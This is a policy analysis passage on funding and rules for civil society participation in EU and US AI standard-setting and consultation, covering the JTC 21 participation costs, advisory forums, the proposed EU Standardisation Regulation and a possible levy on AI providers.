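Finance Watch, based in Brussels, is independent of any regulator. In 2010, after the financial crisis, 22 members of the European Parliament who worked on financial rules published an appeal complaining that they heard constantly from banks and had no comparable source of expertise on the other side. Consumer groups, trade unions and other organisations founded Finance Watch the following year. It hired people who had worked in finance so it could argue about the details of a law as well as its aims.

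Finance Watch has a mixed record. It campaigned for limits on how much of a commodity market a single trader can control, and the EU included such limits in its 2014 law on financial markets. Development charities also wanted them, and the G20 governments had already endorsed the idea. In 2021 the EU reduced the range of contracts the limits cover. Finance Watch also wanted banks to separate their trading from ordinary banking. The European Commission proposed a version of this in 2014, but negotiations stalled and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2017.

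It has clearly given officials and legislators another source of technical advice, but its effect on particular clauses is harder to identify. Its budget of a few million euros is far smaller than the €66.75 million that the largest financial lobbyists declare in Brussels.

EU grants have been one of Finance Watch's main sources of income from the beginning. A 2017 regulation capped the EU's share at 60% of eligible costs and noted that Finance Watch had failed to attract enough stable funding from donors outside the financial industry. Finance Watch still regularly criticises the Commission, including for its plans to simplify financial rules. But the Commission helps to decide the size of the grant, and a cut would hurt Finance Watch badly.

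### Seats without votes in standard-setting

The four Annex III organisations are named after an annex to Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standards, which provides for their grants. The amounts below are yearly averages for work on all kinds of standards, from toys to machinery, and AI is a small part of that work.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Type of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
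| ANEC | Consumers | about €1.37 million | Operating |
| ECOS | The environment | about €833,000 | Operating |
| ETUC | Workers | about €366,000 | Operating |
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | about €1.65 million | Action |

An operating grant helps pay an organisation's running costs, while an action grant pays for particular activities. The four grants add up to about €4.2 million, and the largest goes to a business organisation. If each person costs €80,000, as assumed earlier for the digital rights network EDRi, ETUC's grant would pay for between four and five people to follow all European standards that affect workers.

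The four have generous access within Europe. They can join any CEN or CENELEC technical committee or working group without applying, according to ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), written with the other three and the standards bodies. They are observers in the committees, but in the working groups, where experts draft the standards, their experts have the same rights as all the others. They can also submit a formal opinion when a draft goes to a vote, but they cannot vote. A consumer organisation that loses an argument in the working group therefore has to persuade enough countries to oppose the text.

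Much of this access disappears when the international bodies, ISO and IEC, do the drafting. An organisation has to apply separately to each committee, whose members vote on whether to admit it. Once admitted, it can comment but not vote. According to ECOS, about a third of CEN's standards and three-quarters of CENELEC's originate at these bodies. The agreements governing this exchange are private, so the EU's rules on inclusiveness don't apply to them. Consumer interests make up less than 1% of recorded participants in ISO's technical bodies.

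The European Commission's 2025 evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 found that the standardisation system had become more open, but that small firms and societal groups still struggled to take part, mainly because they lacked money, time and experts. This finding covers participation, but not whether the grants changed the standards. Showing that they did would require comparing drafts with what these organisations asked for, and the public usually can't see the drafts.

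Individual cases suggest that these measures sometimes make a difference. ANEC pressed for years for limits on the cords of window blinds, which can strangle small children, and revised European standards included such limits in 2014. But the Commission had issued safety requirements for blind cords in 2011, and the standards had to meet them. ANEC's experts could help work out the details because the Commission had already settled that the cords must be safe. An organisation that wanted something the Commission had not asked for would have a much harder time getting it into a standard.

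ANEC gets nearly all its money from the EU and the neighbouring EFTA states. This hasn't stopped it from criticising standards or the Commission, but its funders could still limit its advocacy. In 2024 the Commission told environmental organisations that they could no longer use grants from a different EU programme, LIFE, for certain kinds of lobbying aimed at EU institutions. A similar condition on standards grants would do less harm to work in technical committees than to campaigning for better rules on who can vote there.

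### "Fairly balanced" committees

A balance rule costs almost nothing, because the government still chooses a committee's members and only has to make the mix fair. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires the membership of a committee advising the federal government to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and the functions it performs. The Act also generally requires open meetings and public records. It does not cover ordinary calls for comment, which anyone can answer.

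American courts have never agreed on what "fairly balanced" means or whether they can enforce it. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected a complaint that a committee on bacteria in food had no consumer advocates. One judge thought the scientists on it were balanced enough for a technical task, and another thought the question was not one for courts to decide. Ten years later, a district court in Seattle ordered the government to put an environmental representative on two committees that advised it on trade in forest products. In 2008 the appeals court for that region turned down a similar request from public health groups because it found no standard in the Act for judging how balanced a trade committee should be. Another appeals court held in 2020 that judges could hear such claims.

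The clearest recent breach of the Federal Advisory Committee Act shows that winning in court can achieve little. In 2020 the US attorney general set up a commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, sued, and a judge ruled that the commission violated the Act, but by then it had nearly finished its work. The judge let the government publish the report as long as it carried a notice about the violation, so the missing members never had a chance to change the recommendations.

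The European Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies, have a similar rule with weaker legal force. The European Parliament had more success pressing for balance than American litigants did, because it could withhold money. In 2011 it froze part of the budget for expert groups, complaining that companies dominated many of them, and released it the next year after the Commission promised improvements. It froze money again in 2014. In 2016 the Commission adopted rules requiring public calls for applications to most groups, a register of members, and declarations of interests from experts who sit in a personal capacity. The Commission must seek a balance of interests "as far as possible", which gives it wide discretion.

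These rules applied to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission appointed in 2018 to write ethics guidelines. It had 52 members, many of them from industry. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, wrote in 2019 that only four members were ethicists. He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons. He said that other members, including industry representatives, insisted on removing the phrase, and the final guidelines used "critical concerns" instead. This is one member's account of a long negotiation. If it is accurate, industry got the softer wording even though the group had open applications, a public membership list and several civil society members.

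### Urgent laws and narrow consultation

Balance rules are also easy to avoid if an institution can skip the procedure they belong to. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) examined three sets of proposals that the Commission had called urgent, on farm subsidies, migrant smuggling, and companies' responsibility for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. In each case the Commission skipped the usual study of a law's likely effects, which would have required a public consultation.

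The Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations on the farm proposal, which came after large and sometimes violent protests. It told the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that it wanted to hear from those "directly concerned" and already knew roughly what environmental groups thought. Anjinho was not convinced, since the proposal loosened environmental conditions. She also noted that the Commission had not explained why it couldn't have consulted more groups in the same time.

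For the supply-chain proposal, the Commission relied partly on meetings with selected participants in February 2025. Most of those invited came from industry, and the Commission could not explain how it had chosen them. It also gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft.

On 25 November 2025 Anjinho concluded that these and other shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. She accepted that the Commission must sometimes act fast, but objected that it had never defined urgency. She wrote that, on the Commission's reading, any situation could count as urgent if its leaders said so.

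The finding did not change the laws. By then the farm law had been in force for well over a year, and the European Parliament approved the supply-chain changes three weeks later. An ombudsman can only make recommendations, and inquiries are slow. The farm law inquiry took 14 months, while the law itself passed within two months of being proposed.

The finding led the Commission to promise changes to its procedure. In February 2026 it insisted that all three cases had been urgent for objective reasons, but agreed that in future it would record and publish its reasons for skipping steps. It also said it would try to consult more widely even when in a hurry. In April it listed the factors that could make a proposal urgent, including "political context".

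Anjinho closed the cases in June. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she called the reply constructive overall but said it lacked concrete commitments and that "political context" was too vague. She also noted that the promise to keep better records seemed to cover only exemption requests from the Commission's departments, whereas in these cases the order had come from the top.

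Anjinho wrote only that it was unclear whether meetings such as the Commission's "reality checks" allow for balanced representation. The complainants had argued that these meetings give too much weight to big lobbies. *Ombudswoman keeps heat on Commission over fast-tracked rollback agenda* (2026), by the campaign group ClientEarth, presents that argument as a finding of the decision.

Her more specific worry was about timing. Under the April plan, the main way to contribute to an urgent proposal will be a call for evidence, which the Commission issues before it has decided what to propose. A group that replies can describe the problem, but it may get no chance to object to the Commission's solution until the proposal is before Parliament.

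## Which remedies could be used for AI, and at what cost?

A civil society coalition could follow all of JTC 21's working groups for about €700,000 a year, and for under €1 million it could also try to influence the national votes. Europe already has some support for this, including an advisory forum and grants for standards work, but the grants are closed to most groups. The United States has much less support, and its newest AI standards may not go through a public consultation.

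### The EU's advisory forum

The AI Act's advisory forum gives companies, universities and civil society a formal role in advising the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the forum's membership must balance commercial with non-commercial interests, and small firms with larger ones. The Commission must consult the forum when it prepares a request for standards or drafts common specifications, which are technical rules it can adopt itself if harmonised standards are missing or inadequate.

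The European Commission chose 174 members for the forum from more than 700 applicants. Five bodies have permanent seats, including CEN and CENELEC, whose standards other members may want to criticise.

ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from registered non-profits, or 21%. ECNL, a non-profit that works on civil society's legal rights and has a member on the forum, treats this as the share of seats held by public-interest groups. The figure is only a rough guide, because trade associations can also register as non-profits and some academics work on rights. The Act's balance test compares commercial with non-commercial interests, so a forum with enough academics could pass it with very few civil society members.

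The forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and in April 2026 ECNL (2026) and other organisations complained to the AI Office that it had announced neither the members nor a first meeting. The forum first met on 19 June. ECNL points out that by then it had missed the work on guidelines for high-risk systems and on the 2026 amendments to the Act. The forum also started too late to advise on the Commission's requests to JTC 21, which date from 2023 and 2025.

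At the forum's second meeting, on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The co-chairs are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the digital rights group CDT Europe, who represents the non-commercial side, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, who represents the commercial side. Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice. The forum does not seem to have published an opinion yet.

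The forum narrows the gap in presence between AI firms and civil society at little cost to the Commission, but it doesn't increase anyone's capacity to contribute. In a six-hour plenary, 174 members would have about two minutes each, so the useful work will have to happen in sub-groups, which favours members whose employers can spare them. The forum also writes opinions at the request of the Commission or the Board, so it has limited control over what it advises on.

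The Act requires only two forum meetings a year, which is a slow pace for AI policy. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. Unless a sub-group works on the template between plenaries, the forum will have no collective view to offer.

### Who already pays for participation

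The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had used action grants to help civil society and small firms take part in setting AI standards, in addition to its regular funding for the four Annex III organisations. The regular funding grew between 2015 and 2023 as new laws came to rely on standards.

But few groups can apply for it. EISMEA, the agency that manages the grants, says its 2026 call is by invitation only and reserved for four beneficiaries. A digital rights or safety-focused group with good AI engineers would therefore have to work through one of the four or find private money.

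The money is also uncertain after 2027. The European Commission (2025) has proposed merging four funding programmes into one for the internal market and customs from 2028. At a March 2026 hearing, the small-business federation SMEunited asked for dedicated money in the next long-term budget, according to the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups. Without dedicated money, organisations such as Small Business Standards might have to compete with unrelated projects for funding.

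Other governments offer less, and none of the programmes below pays a group to follow an AI rule from first draft to final text. In Britain, the national standards body BSI trains volunteers to represent consumers on its committees. BSI and two research institutes also run the AI Standards Hub, which offers guidance and training on AI standards. Canada's industry ministry pays consumer groups for research, which can include work on AI. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST set up a consortium on AI safety with more than 200 members, including civil society groups, but members had to supply their own staff.

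### The proposed Standardisation Regulation

On 6 October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, COM(2026) 780, to replace the 2012 law that recognises the Annex III organisations. The Commission expects it to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness. Bonini (2026), in *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*, puts the expected savings at €300 million a year.

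Several changes would speed up the timetable. The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests and could use common specifications as a fallback. Companies could rely on some interim documents before the full standard was finished. The Commission could also make more use of technical specifications written elsewhere, and send requests to organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.

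Common specifications would move the drafting from a private committee to the Commission. This might help civil society, because the Commission is subject to EU rules on access to documents and must consult the advisory forum on any common specifications for AI. However, businesses have had most of the meetings with senior officials on AI, so the drafting could become easier to trace without becoming much more balanced. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications for the AI Act, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

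Letting other organisations write standards would give a consumer group that can barely follow JTC 21 more committees to watch. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, and expects open-source communities to benefit. Many important software standards come from bodies that EU law doesn't recognise.

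The most useful change for outsiders is a duty to publish participants' names. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by a Greek open-technology organisation, reports that the revision would require standards bodies to list all stakeholders who took part in developing each standard. If the lists name employers, they would resolve most of the dispute about who sits on JTC 21, but they would not show whom its consultants represent.

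#### What happens to the Annex III organisations

The proposal keeps the organisations' place in the system and strengthens the duty of standards bodies to ensure effective participation. Their main worry is how far their role, and the money for it, will extend. In a press release carried by EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), Small Business Standards, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation say that the proposal seems to limit their part to "standardisation activities in support of Union legislation". (They refer to "Annex II" organisations, apparently because the annexes would be renumbered.)

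This limit would do little harm to work on the AI Act's harmonised standards, because the Commission has requested them. It could matter more for SC 42, the international AI committee where much of what JTC 21 uses begins. Work on an international text that the Commission has not requested might not qualify for support.

The three organisations also want the EU to keep paying for small-business experts. Free access to standards will reduce the standards bodies' sales income, and the organisations fear that support for participation will be cut to make up the loss. They like other parts of the proposal, including the digital tools. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, again welcomed the aims but called for stronger representation.

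ANEC, the consumer organisation, set out its demands before the proposal came out. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* reports that ANEC wanted a permanent team within the Commission to assess standards, and faster procedures only if they did not weaken inclusiveness. ANEC's *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation* also calls for stable funding, more transparency about who participates and better tools for remote work. It accepts interim documents only as a last resort and with full stakeholder involvement. The proposal partly meets the demand for transparency, but its wider use of interim documents looks hard to reconcile with ANEC's position.

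Before the proposal, the environmental organisation ECOS also wrote in its *EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025) that civil society still faced barriers to meaningful participation. The trade union confederation ETUC had joined the other three in a 2025 paper on widening access to international committees. The proposal leaves that task largely to better coordination by the EU.

Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text. CEN and CENELEC want the main AI standards ready by the end of 2026, so the new rules will probably come too late for the first versions and apply only to revisions.

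### The price of a year in JTC 21

Suppose a coalition of civil society groups wants one technical expert in each of JTC 21's five working groups. The budget below assumes that an expert costs €110,000 a year with overheads and a coordinator €80,000. Each expert makes four trips a year, and the coalition makes another four to plenary meetings.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts | 5 full-time | €550,000 |
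| Coordinator | 1 full-time | €80,000 |
| Travel | 24 trips at €1,500 | €36,000 |
| National standards bodies | 5 memberships at €2,000 | €10,000 |
| **Following every working group** | | **€676,000** |
| Work in national committees | One day a week in 10 countries | €160,000 |
| Legal and technical advice | Fixed sum | €100,000 |
| **Following the groups and working on the votes** | | **€936,000** |

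Salaries make up most of the cost, so the total depends mainly on how much of the experts' time a working group takes. If half-time experts were enough, the full budget would fall to €661,000. Half-time work might be realistic for a quiet group, but probably not for one resolving enquiry comments. Five experts would be a slightly larger team than Microsoft or IBM had on the committee in early 2025.

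National committees decide how each country votes, and one well-prepared member can make a real difference there. Yet a coalition would be most tempted to cut its work in these committees.

The full budget is more than two and a half times ETUC's average EU grant, which has to cover every kind of standard. The budget equals 22% of the four Annex III grants combined and about 0.3% of what the Commission hopes to save with its new Regulation. The coalition could also spend less by adding experts to ANEC, which already has people in all five groups.

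#### A levy on large providers

The EU could pay from its general budget or charge the companies that sell the AI. With a levy in proportion to revenue, the rate is simply the budget divided by the total revenue it applies to. If large providers had €20 billion of AI revenue in the EU between them (an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic), the rate would be:

€936,000 ÷ €20 billion = 0.0047%, or about €47 per million euros of revenue

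A provider with €5 billion of that revenue would pay €234,000. Dividing the bill equally would be simpler but would put a much heavier burden on a company like Mistral than on Google.

Lobbying budgets give a better sense of scale because companies have declared them. Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft together declared at least €34 million a year for lobbying the EU, and the whole coalition would cost less than 3% of that. Basing the levy on declared lobbying would be a mistake, however, because companies could then reduce what they owe by declaring less.

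The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent for charging large technology companies. It requires the largest online platforms to pay the Commission's costs of supervising them, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission had calculated the fee. In September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled in their favour because the Commission had set the method in the wrong type of legal act, but it did not reject the fee itself. A levy to fund participation in AI consultations would need its own legal basis and a carefully written formula, and the companies would probably challenge it even then.

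Companies might reasonably object to funding their opponents. An independent board like Michigan's could partly address this objection by choosing recipients for their expertise and funding groups that disagree with one another.

### Adapting the older schemes to AI

| Remedy | Gap it mainly closes | Who would pay | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats on an advisory forum | Presence | Mostly the members | Drafts can move faster than the forum meets |
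| Grants for standards work | Capacity | EU budget or a levy | Only four organisations are eligible |
| Public lists of participants | None, but they reveal gaps in presence | Standards bodies | Consultants' clients stay hidden |
| Payment after a proceeding | Capacity | A levy or taxpayers | Many consultations end without a decision |
| Standing advocate | Capacity, and perhaps influence | A levy or taxpayers | There is no single regulator to appear before |

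Utility schemes are unusually easy to finance because the regulator can add the cost to customers' bills. No AI regulator sets the price of chatbot subscriptions, so the money for an AI scheme has to come from taxes or a levy, and hostile legislators could cut either one.

The lack of a single regulator also makes a standing advocate harder to design. A utility advocate appears before one commission under one set of procedures, while an American AI advocate would have to deal with the Commerce Department, the FTC, the White House and dozens of states. In Europe, the AI Office would be a more natural counterpart, since it supervises general-purpose models and organises the codes of practice. But an advocate attached to it would still need experts in JTC 21, because that committee drafts the standards, not the Commission.

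Advance grants would suit AI consultations much better than payment afterwards, because groups in California can wait years to be paid, whereas the EU's code for general-purpose AI was drafted in ten months. Payment by results would also be awkward, because a request for information may not lead to a decision. Canada's test for telecommunications, under which a participant must have helped the regulator understand the issues, would be easier to apply to AI than California's, which requires a contribution to the decision.

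Funding doesn't give a group access to a company's models. Utility advocates can read what the utility files, but AI developers hold much of the evidence. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

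One remedy would be to let a few security-cleared experts from an advocate's office read what providers send to the AI Office. They could then tell officials when a company's objection to a test was wrong, although they couldn't explain why to their own members. Companies would reasonably worry about leaks, particularly of information on biological or cyber risks. But they already show some of this information to outside testers, so the risk is probably manageable.

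### Consultation under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

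The auditors are the only people outside the government and the companies known to have a formal role. They are independent in that they work for other firms, but the companies hire them, and their job is to check compliance with standards rather than to argue for stricter ones. The government does not appear to have opened a public docket on the standards.

The government probably doesn't have to seek public comment on the accord, because section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act covers binding rules and the accord is voluntary. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires balanced membership when the government sets up or uses a group with outside members to get collective advice, but officials can avoid this requirement by meeting the companies one at a time.

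Private negotiation is defensible for a voluntary scheme, since companies are promising to do things that no law requires, and a long consultation would delay those measures. But voluntary standards often become the starting point for later rules. If Congress or an agency eventually makes these controls compulsory, civil society groups will have to argue against a text that the companies already follow, and only the companies will have data on how well it works.

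NIST could remedy this at little cost by publishing the draft and taking comments for 30 days, but it would have to start almost immediately to meet a January deadline. A later review of the standards would be a more realistic opportunity. Paying for participation would achieve little before then, because there is nothing to participate in.

### Do AI drafting tools help small groups?

AI tools reduce the time it takes to read a long draft, compare it with the previous version and propose amendments. If AI doubled what EDRi and Meta could each do in an hour, Meta's relative advantage would stay the same, but EDRi might gain more because it could answer consultations it would otherwise have missed, whereas Meta presumably answers all the important ones already. A small group could now produce something like Meta's long table of amendments to the AI Act, though someone who knows the law would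 still need to check it.

The best evidence on who uses AI writing tools comes from consumer complaints rather than consultation responses. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) estimates that AI had helped to write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by late 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas with less education, at 19.9% compared with 17.4% elsewhere, which suggests that the tools reach people who may find official writing difficult. But companies had adopted them at least as quickly, with AI helping to write about 24% of the text in corporate press releases. These figures are now two years old and probably well below current use.

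A case in California shows the risk of increasing the volume of comments. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted seven to five to reject two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted campaign software. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written to it.

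The comments may not have decided the vote, since gas companies and local politicians were also campaigning against the rules. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that mass campaigns never work. Most research on them concerns federal agencies, and a board that includes local elected officials may care more than an agency does about how many people seem angry.

AI also makes form letters harder to recognise as copies. If software rewrites each one in a different style, officials have to compare arguments instead of words. They can use AI for this too, as Canada did, but they risk losing unusual comments.

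Careless use of AI can hurt a small group more than a large one. Deloitte Australia partly refunded the government in October 2025 after a report it had prepared with the help of AI turned out to contain invented references. Deloitte could survive the embarrassment, but if a three-person charity whose main asset is its reputation for accuracy made a similar mistake, officials might be much less willing to read its next submission.

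These tools help least in JTC 21, where influence depends on attending meetings and sustaining an objection. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents also should not leave the bodies involved, so an expert who pasted a draft into a commercial chatbot could well be breaking those rules. A large company can run a model on its own servers, which at least keeps the draft in-house. A coalition could do the same with an open-weight model for a small addition to the budget above.
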